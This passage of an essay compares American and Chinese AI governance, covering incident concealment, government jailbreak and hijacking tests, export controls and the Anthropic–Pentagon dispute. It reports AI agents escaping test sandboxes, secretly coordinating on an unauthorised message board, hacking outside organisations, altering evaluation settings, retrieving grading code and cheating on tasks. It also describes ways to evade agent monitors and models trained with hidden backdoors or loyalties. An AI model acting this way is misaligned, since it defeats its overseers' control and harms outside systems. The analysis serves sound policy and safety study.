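The programme may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also tied city officials' promotion to safety. Some of this decline may be real, but city officials then had the same reason to falsify their numbers.

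An earlier study by Fisman and Wang, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), bears more directly on whether anyone can inspect a powerful organisation. They found that workers at Chinese companies whose executives had political connections died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. In years without a fatal accident, the connected companies also had fewer reported major safety violations. This difference disappeared after a fatal accident, which suggests that inspectors left connected companies alone until somebody died.

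In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman said that people underestimate how those given strong incentives will game them, though he argued neither for nor against such incentives. Democracies have the same problem. In 2014, a doctor revealed that staff at an American veterans' hospital had falsified waiting times, and investigators found similar manipulation at other hospitals, where managers' bonuses depended partly on meeting targets. The cheating resembles what Fisman and Wang found, but here the doctor could go to the press, and the cabinet secretary responsible resigned within weeks.

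A government that punishes AI developers for every incident they report should therefore expect fewer reports, whether or not there are fewer incidents. This applies equally to California's reporting law and to any rules Beijing might introduce.

### The Windscale fire

Democratic governments also hide accidents, especially in weapons programmes. In October 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for British nuclear weapons caught fire at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, and spread radioactive material over the surrounding farms. The staff were overstretched, partly because the government wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban testing.

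An inquiry led by the physicist William Penney into the 1957 Windscale reactor fire finished its report in about two weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the report because he feared it would turn the US Congress against sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. He published a milder account that stressed errors of judgement by the staff, and the public couldn't read the full report until 1988.

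Even so, people near Windscale learned about the danger much sooner than people in Sverdlovsk. Within days, officials banned the sale of milk from an area that grew to about 200 square miles. The government also permanently closed both of the site's plutonium reactors. In 1959, Parliament passed a law requiring nuclear reactor operators to obtain a licence, but exempted the state's Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

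John Cockcroft, the physicist who directed Britain's main atomic research laboratory, had insisted on putting filters at the top of the reactor chimneys. Engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies" until the fire, when they trapped much of the radioactive dust and did more than any other precaution to limit the fallout. Although Britain was a democracy, the filters had little to do with voters or courts. The country was rushing, and it was lucky that Cockcroft persisted.

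### Government tests of Chinese models

No known AI accident compares with these disasters, so the evidence on AI comes mostly from tests. In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The safest DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted for them to find. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

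CAISI is not neutral, since its job includes advancing American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to attribute to a biased choice of questions. Still, a model that helps a criminal is too obedient, which makes misuse more likely but doesn't mean its developer has lost control. Hijacking is closer to loss of control, because the agent stops doing what its user wants, although only after an attacker interferes.

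Newer results vary more. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software and did not state a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

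Part of the remaining gap comes from how CAISI ran the tests. It used American models with the companies' extra safeguards, such as separate programs that screen conversations, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. The comparison fairly reflects what a criminal could do with each model, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

Misuse of the best Chinese models has become more dangerous since then, because the models are better at hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards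 on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

Chinese developers also publish less about safety. Anthropic reports that as of 2025, none of the 13 leading Chinese developers had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. According to CAISI, Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. But American officials can also be slow to publish test results. A former official complained in Just Security that the government's results for DeepSeek's R1 had gone unpublished for months.

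Chinese models have also shown some signs of control problems. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the model cheated in tests. An incident database entry, OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), describes Kimi K3 using a configuration error made by British testers to get from their test environment onto the internet, where it did no direct harm.

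### When anyone can download the model

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, which makes their safeguards easier to remove. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models without the developer's filters or retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can switch the model off, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it.

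According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, acknowledging that it would lose control of the model once they were public. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai also restricted the most sensitive hacking features to approved security partners. The delay was short, but Z.ai took this precaution despite the competition.

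Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Removing knowledge suits an open-weight model better than adding a filter, because users can switch a filter off. A skilled attacker could still retrain the model on the missing material, and even without it the model is far more useful to hackers than its predecessor.

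Open weights have benefits too. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate because it couldn't get help from American models, according to Axios. Safeguards that can't distinguish attackers from defenders also hinder the defenders.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke in belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills in July 2026 when they escaped from the test environment. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the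 test, rather than to steal the answers.

This was a loss of control on a small scale. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack another company, and the staff didn't know the agents were cooperating. On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

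Parrack lists other incidents involving OpenAI's agents over the summer. The agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. In December 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had also disclosed that agents left test environments and hacked other systems, and that the European Commission planned to investigate both companies.

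OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". It paused work more than once and cancelled a model release over safety concerns. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

Outside inspection also found problems that the company could fix. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could evade it. When the tests began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn new behaviour by trial and error. OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model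 misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors all such runs, and all evaluations, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

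Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and a safety researcher could mishandle them. But even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could deter honest reporting, because the remaining staff may not know what is allowed. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

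This is the first step of the argument about dictatorships, but it happened inside an American company. The researchers could then write an open letter and give their side to the Associated Press, whereas Abramova and Grinberg had to hide their evidence for more than a decade.

### Did accountability prevent anything?

California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and OpenAI already faced lawsuits over harm to users, so the company had reason to expect legal trouble if its agents hurt someone. That wasn't enough to make it isolate 1,200 agents properly or to prevent the break-in.

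Accountability did make it easier for others to learn from the incident. METR's findings were public within about six weeks, and other developers could check whether their own agents had a hidden way to communicate. NIST, the US government's standards institute, has issued key practices for incident readiness in AI training and evaluation. These measures may well have prevented some incidents, although nobody can count how many, and they would have been more useful in June.

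Courts and newspapers mostly act after something has gone wrong. The threat of punishment can deter carelessness beforehand, but it deters less when managers underestimate the risk or think that losing to a competitor would be worse than a fine. Punishment would come too late after a loss of control that nobody could reverse. An inspector who could examine a test environment in advance, and stop the test if it was unsafe, would protect people much better. However, OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, and METR had no legal power to stop anything.

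China has the opposite weakness. The Communist Party can stop any company's work in a day, as when regulators halted Ant Group's stock market listing. But the officials who could give the order depend on reports from people with reasons to hide bad news, and no independent group can publish its findings against the party's wishes. A government could have both the information and the power to stop a project, but neither of these two reliably does.

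### Government, company, money or competition?

If the type of government determined how well developers control their AI, models from the same country would behave alike. They don't. Gray Swan, a security company, measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) includes these American models:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
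| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, although their developers all work under the same federal government. Google's two models differ by a factor of nearly eight, so even knowing which company built a model doesn't reliably predict how often it will cheat. OpenAI had the best result less than five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Either it learned a lot from the attack or these scenarios don't capture some of what went wrong in July. Cheating on a task is much less serious than escaping from a laboratory, but both involve a model pursuing a goal by means its developer didn't intend.

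Chinese models also differ from one another. DeepSeek's models resisted hijacking poorly in 2025 and GLM-5.2 resisted it well in 2026, although the party leadership was the same. Still, American models were better than Chinese ones at refusing dangerous requests in almost every comparison, and differences between individual companies don't explain that gap.

Money may explain some of it. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was a tiny fraction of OpenAI's, and safety teams, screening programs and outside tests all require money and compute. Publishing weights also helps a company with little computing power win users, because they can run the model on their own machines. A poor American start-up might make the same choices. China's rules probably contribute too, because they push developers to focus their testing on forbidden speech and don't require them to test whether a model would help someone make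 biological weapons.

Resources can also increase the danger, because a company needs a lot of compute to run 1,200 agents at once and its models must be good at hacking to break into anything. On ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks in six hours and Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek. American developers may have had the most serious known incidents partly because they have the most capable agents. If so, Chinese developers will face similar problems as they catch up, and export controls that keep them behind will also delay those problems.

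Anthropic argues that a close race would make American and Chinese companies more likely to release models without adequate tests, and governments more reluctant to regulate them. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument without assuming that either government is worse. A larger American lead over China would still leave American companies under pressure from one another to release models without adequate tests.

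The type of government still matters, but the evidence that it affects what happens after an accident is much stronger than the evidence that it affects whether accidents happen. It also affects which accidents become known. The United States looks reckless in a list of known AI incidents partly because American companies, journalists and evaluators disclose so much. If hundreds of agents had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked only Chinese computers, foreigners might not have heard about it yet.

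This American advantage depends on frontier AI remaining a mostly civilian business. Compound 19 and Windscale both made material for weapons, and military secrecy gave both governments a reason to lie. If the United States turned AGI development into a classified project, METR could lose its access or its freedom to publish, and an engineer who told a reporter about an escaped agent could go to prison.

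## Does it matter which government gets AGI first?

An AGI that escapes its developers threatens everyone, whichever government they answer to. If the AGI instead does whatever its owner tells it to, the danger depends on what the owner wants and who can stop him.

### The case against an authoritarian winner

Anthropic argues that powerful AI would free dictators from depending on human enforcers, who sometimes refuse to obey. China's treatment of its minorities suggests that its government would use that power. Some parts of this argument have better evidence than others.

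Refusals to obey orders have mattered. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where the coup's opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusing doesn't always help. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it, but other commanders obeyed, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

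The main evidence of intent comes from Xinjiang, a region in western China where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. Anthropic points to the security agencies' use of facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance there. Independent evidence supports this. Leaked Chinese documents, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, show that a data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

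But that system only helped to choose whom to detain. People made the arrests and guarded the camps, and the authorities hired tens of thousands of extra police. They seem to have found enough willing recruits, so the need for human enforcers didn't protect the Uyghurs. That need probably gives more protection to a country's majority, whose relatives serve in the police. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition reduced later unrest, which suggests that AI already strengthens the Chinese state. But no government has yet replaced its police with machines, so that part of the argument is a forecast.

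China's repression at home is also limited evidence of how it would treat foreigners. Anthropic says China exports surveillance technology to other autocrats, hacks foreign governments and companies, and buys AI to coordinate swarms of unmanned military vehicles. The exports are the most worrying for people elsewhere, because they help other rulers stifle dissent. American agencies also hack foreign targets and buy military AI, so those activities don't distinguish the two governments.

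### The view from a third country

Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, posted *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* on the forum LessWrong in 2025. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party and USG for the US government.) He accepts for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the national interest of the country that built it, and asks why a foreigner should prefer one country's AGI to the other's.

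Several people answered that America has courts, elections, a free press and non-profit organisations that could stop someone from using an early AGI to take power. One added that Chinese censorship would hide reckless decisions from the world. Another replied that the two countries are "equally opaque" because leading laboratories publish little in either. That may be true of research secrets, but disputes over power are more visible in America. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon in 2026, the case made public its chief executive's emails with a senior defence official. A Chinese company is very unlikely to bring such a case against the People's Liberation Army.

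One participant argued that China has checks of its own. In traditional Chinese thought, an oppressive ruler loses the mandate of heaven and his subjects may revolt. The participant thought that the masses could likewise force an unpopular Communist leader to change course. But obedient AI police would remove the check of revolt more directly than any other.

Another participant expected China to share the wealth from AGI more fairly, because the gains from American productivity have gone largely to the rich. Others replied that although Xi Jinping has campaigned against inequality, he also opposes what he calls "welfarism". They added that American voters could demand a different economic system if AGI upended their lives, though this assumes that elections still matter by then.

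People outside both countries can't vote in either, so how each treats other nations may matter more to them. The participants said little about this, and the record doesn't clearly favour America. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The United States has invaded several countries since then, including Iraq in 2003, on the mistaken grounds that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. However, China was much weaker than the United States for most of this period, which may be the only reason for its restraint. It has pressed its claims in the South China Sea harder as its navy has grown, and it cracked down on Hong Kong after promising Britain in a treaty that the territory would have a high degree of autonomy.

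The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the closest precedent for one country alone having a decisive weapon. The United States didn't use its monopoly to conquer anyone. But it had only about nine bombs in 1946, far too few to rule the world, so this was a limited test of its restraint.

American checks also protect Americans much better than they protect foreigners. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, but the agency continued its surveillance of foreigners abroad.

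One participant doubted that anybody faces a choice between American and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice might be whether China gets AGI 3 to 6 months after America or 6 to 12 months after. If so, how the American government behaves in those months could matter more to the rest of the world than the character of the Chinese government.

### If nobody can resist the winner

Another participant thought artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be so powerful that the differences between political systems would hardly matter. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that liberal democracy relies on a balance of power in which no individual can defeat everyone else. An obedient ASI would end that balance, whichever country built it.

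Suppose DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, develops the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president ordered the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence could defeat it, and DARPA could refuse any demand from Congress to hand over control. Democracy would then survive only if whoever controlled the superintelligence allowed it to.

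The essay allows for two exceptions. Progress might be slow enough, and access to AI wide enough, that a new model could never overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or developers might train the superintelligence to protect democracy even against the superintelligence's owners. But it would then have to resist attempts to change that part of its training, so nobody could correct a mistake there. It might also prevent people from replacing democracy with something better.

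A reply to the essay objects that one group is unlikely to gain uncontested control. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are competing, and several may stay roughly level. America failed to build stable governments in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan despite overwhelming military superiority, and nuclear weapons didn't lead to totalitarian rule. People inside the winning organisation might also leak its plans, sabotage them or defect.

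The objection about insiders is weak if AI can do the insiders' jobs. The objection about failed occupations is weak for the same reason, because America lacked loyal local police and officials, and obedient machines could do their work. A better objection is that several rivals may be about equally advanced. Someone who used a slightly better model to try to take over a country would face opponents with models almost as good. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on one project getting far ahead of the others.

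Even if one does, the winner's form of government could still matter. Xi already commands the army and answers to almost nobody, so he wouldn't need to seize power. In a democracy, a leader who wanted that much power would have to break the law or dismantle the limits on his office, and others would have some chance to stop him.

### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could remove that chance. Coups have always needed soldiers to take part and officials to go along. The paper describes three ways in which a small group, or even one person, could stage a coup without their help.

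The simplest is to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. A president could say that robotic soldiers must obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable because human soldiers must too. But human soldiers can refuse an order to arrest the opposition, while robots will carry it out unless someone has trained them to refuse.

A second method is to hide the loyalty. A developer could train a model to serve him secretly while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might deploy them without knowing whom they served. Some experimental evidence suggests that this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably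 remove this behaviour. A hidden loyalty that survived for years and across several generations of models would be much harder to create, and nobody has shown that it can be done.

The remaining method is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could have the only AI that is better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could run millions of copies of it instead of hiring people who might report them. They could attack immediately, but an elected leader could instead use the advantage to win arguments, discredit opponents and weaken institutions one at a time.

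Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several institutions. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, describe a slower danger that doesn't require a plot. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for society to resist. A country stays in the corridor because state and society keep limiting each other's power.

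Technology affects the balance of power between a government and its citizens. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that manufacturing helped to bring about democracy because it made mass protest both more likely and more costly to suppress. AGI could reverse this. A government that gets its income from automated companies has less to fear from a strike. It could also monitor individuals by analysing huge streams of data about their daily lives. Officials might adopt each tool for a good reason, such as catching tax fraud, but the tools together could still create a state that nobody can resist.

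Bullock and colleagues also warn of the opposite failure, in which everyone has AGI and private groups become too powerful for the state to govern. This risk limits how widely developers should share their systems. Giving access to a legislature, a court and independent auditors would make a coup harder without giving criminals the same abilities.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over two contract terms has already tested some American checks on government power. The most detailed account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon hadn't treated these terms as a security risk.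 It had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress created to guard against sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

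Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon said it didn't want to do what the terms prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding how the military could use AI. This position has a good democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in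 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by choosing another supplier, without stopping its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it due process. The government had suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access that would let it do this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

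The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk to the Pentagon's information systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority thought it was Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of new technology, and that he had stayed within the law and the Constitution. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed at the hearing in May how unpredictable AI is. But the models the Pentagon would use instead are equally unpredictable.

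On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court grants a rehearing, the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

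The dispute supports both sides of the argument about American AGI. Anthropic refused a demand from the military, criticised the government in public and won in one court. Jack Ma had no comparable recourse when he criticised Chinese regulators. But the president and the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for insisting on limits, and one court let part of the punishment stand. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, and one company's refusal doesn't restrain a government that can buy a similar model elsewhere.

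A win for Anthropic would have protected Americans less than it seems. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. The surveillance limit covered Americans, but the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking.

### A company, a government or a coalition?

If neither a company nor a president can be trusted with AGI alone, perhaps several governments should control it together. Forethought, a research organisation, considers this option in *AGI and World Government* (2026), which it labels as work in progress. The paper discusses who should run the first AGI project if that project might become powerful enough to govern the world.

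A company is the least likely of the three to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. But if it succeeded, the result could be worse. Company boards aren't designed to control political power, and an AGI that obeyed the chief executive could make him a dictator. Even if the board kept control, power would rest with a few large shareholders. Forethought also expects governments to step in before a company gets that far. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests this expectation is realistic, although he wanted access to Claude rather than control of Anthropic.

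A national project has a more legitimate claim to power, at least in a democracy. But if its leaders abuse the project, no stronger authority at home can take it over. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips, though they might not act in time.

Forethought therefore prefers a coalition of democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The coalition would begin with temporary rules and renegotiate them later. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get a large share of the benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

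Forethought would leave authoritarian countries out of the project, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join, which is still high enough that some members might not stay democratic.

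The coalition's greatest strength, that it could include every country that makes essential parts for advanced chips, is also a danger because it would leave outsiders with little leverage. One leader would be less likely to take control of it than of a national project, but the coalition would be better able to dominate everyone else. China would have good reason to fear it, and Forethought acknowledges that excluded countries might steal the models, cut corners on safety or attack. It also says explicitly that its recommendations do not imply that such a project is the best option overall. If no project is likely to dominate the world, several competing companies might be safer than any of the three, because nobody would have exclusive access to the best AI.

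### Checks that would have to survive

For American control of AGI to be safer than Chinese control, at least five checks would have to keep working after AGI arrives:

- Courts must be able to stop an abuse before it becomes irreversible, and officials must obey them.
- Congress must know what the most capable systems can do and be able to cut off their funding.
- AI systems in the army, police and civil service must refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the president, and no small group may be able to retrain them in secret.
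- Inspectors, journalists and whistleblowers must be able to find and report hidden loyalties or misuse.
- Elections must take place on time, and losers must leave office, including those who control an AGI.

The courts are quick enough for some disputes. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported in April that a court had stopped the government from enforcing part of its ban on Claude. Lin's final ruling took about four more months. A similar ruling on AGI might come too late if self-improving AI made years of progress in that time. The Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation in April, partly because the country was at war. Judges would probably be at least as reluctant to interfere with a secret AGI project during a crisis.

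Refusal by the AI itself would be faster, because it could happen as soon as someone gave the order. A promise to use AI only lawfully isn't enough, since the leader giving the order may also choose the lawyers who declare it legal. Congress could ban some uses in advance and require independent tests of whether military AI refuses them. That would also answer the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic, because elected legislators would set the limits.

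All five checks mainly protect Americans. People elsewhere would need something to bargain with, which some countries have. The Netherlands, for example, has the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government could ask for enforceable guarantees in return for continued supplies, but it would have to do so before AGI could design replacement machines.

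## What is the case for denying a rival chips and models?

China needs technology from the United States and Taiwan as well as the Netherlands. American companies design the best AI chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep the best chips and chip-making machines out of China, and American AI companies have tried to keep their models from Chinese competitors. Whether these restrictions are wise depends on how much they slow China down and on what the United States does with the extra time.

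### What can a country withhold?

Large machines are much easier to withhold than information.

| Item | How denial works | How easy it is to watch | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | The few makers refuse to sell or repair them | Easy, because each machine has a known buyer | Older machines, spare parts and unlicensed repairs |
| High-bandwidth memory | The few makers refuse to sell it | Fairly easy | Buyers strip it from other products |
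| AI chips | Sellers need a licence | Hard, because many resellers handle them | Smugglers and shell companies |
| Remote use of data centres | The data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies | Fairly easy, if it checks its customers | Tenants who hide their owners |
| Model weights | Developers guard the files | Very hard, because a thief leaves the original in place | Hackers and disloyal staff |
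| Access to models | Developers refuse to open accounts | Partly possible, from patterns of use | Fake accounts and resellers |
| Research methods | Developers stop publishing them | Very hard | Papers, and staff who change jobs |

The hardest item to smuggle is an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the smallest circuits on a chip. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and each is about the size of a bus. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China can't legally buy one and struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers without it. But denying machines takes years to have its full effect, because Chinese factories can keep using the older machines they already own.

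Chips are harder to track, since one worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in a suitcase. If a Chinese company instead rents chips in Malaysia and uses them over the internet, the owner keeps the chips and can cut off the company's access overnight. Nobody can do that with a chip that has already reached Shenzhen, unless it contains a remote switch.

Distillation lets a developer with access to a stronger model copy part of its ability. The developer sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It doesn't obtain the weights and still needs chips for the training, but it gets worked examples of difficult reasoning and programming that it would have needed far more money and computing power to produce itself. The stronger model's owner sees only customers asking questions. It can check their identities, look for suspicious patterns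 or hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but a developer can still train on any answer good enough to sell.

American companies mostly decide for themselves who may use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms headquartered in China or another restricted region, no matter where the companies themselves are based. According to Chhabra, no other frontier developer had gone that far.

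### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It has mostly tightened them, with several reversals.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | BIS changes the performance limits to catch chips that Nvidia had adapted for China, and covers Chinese-owned companies abroad |
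| December 2024 | BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on model weights |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China |
| May 2025 | BIS says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration allows H20 sales again |
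| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad |
| December 2026 | Congressional negotiators release a defence bill that would tighten the chip controls |

BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the early rules were meant to keep China from getting technology to modernise its armed forces. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within those limits. President Trump stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 as part of a trade war, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*.

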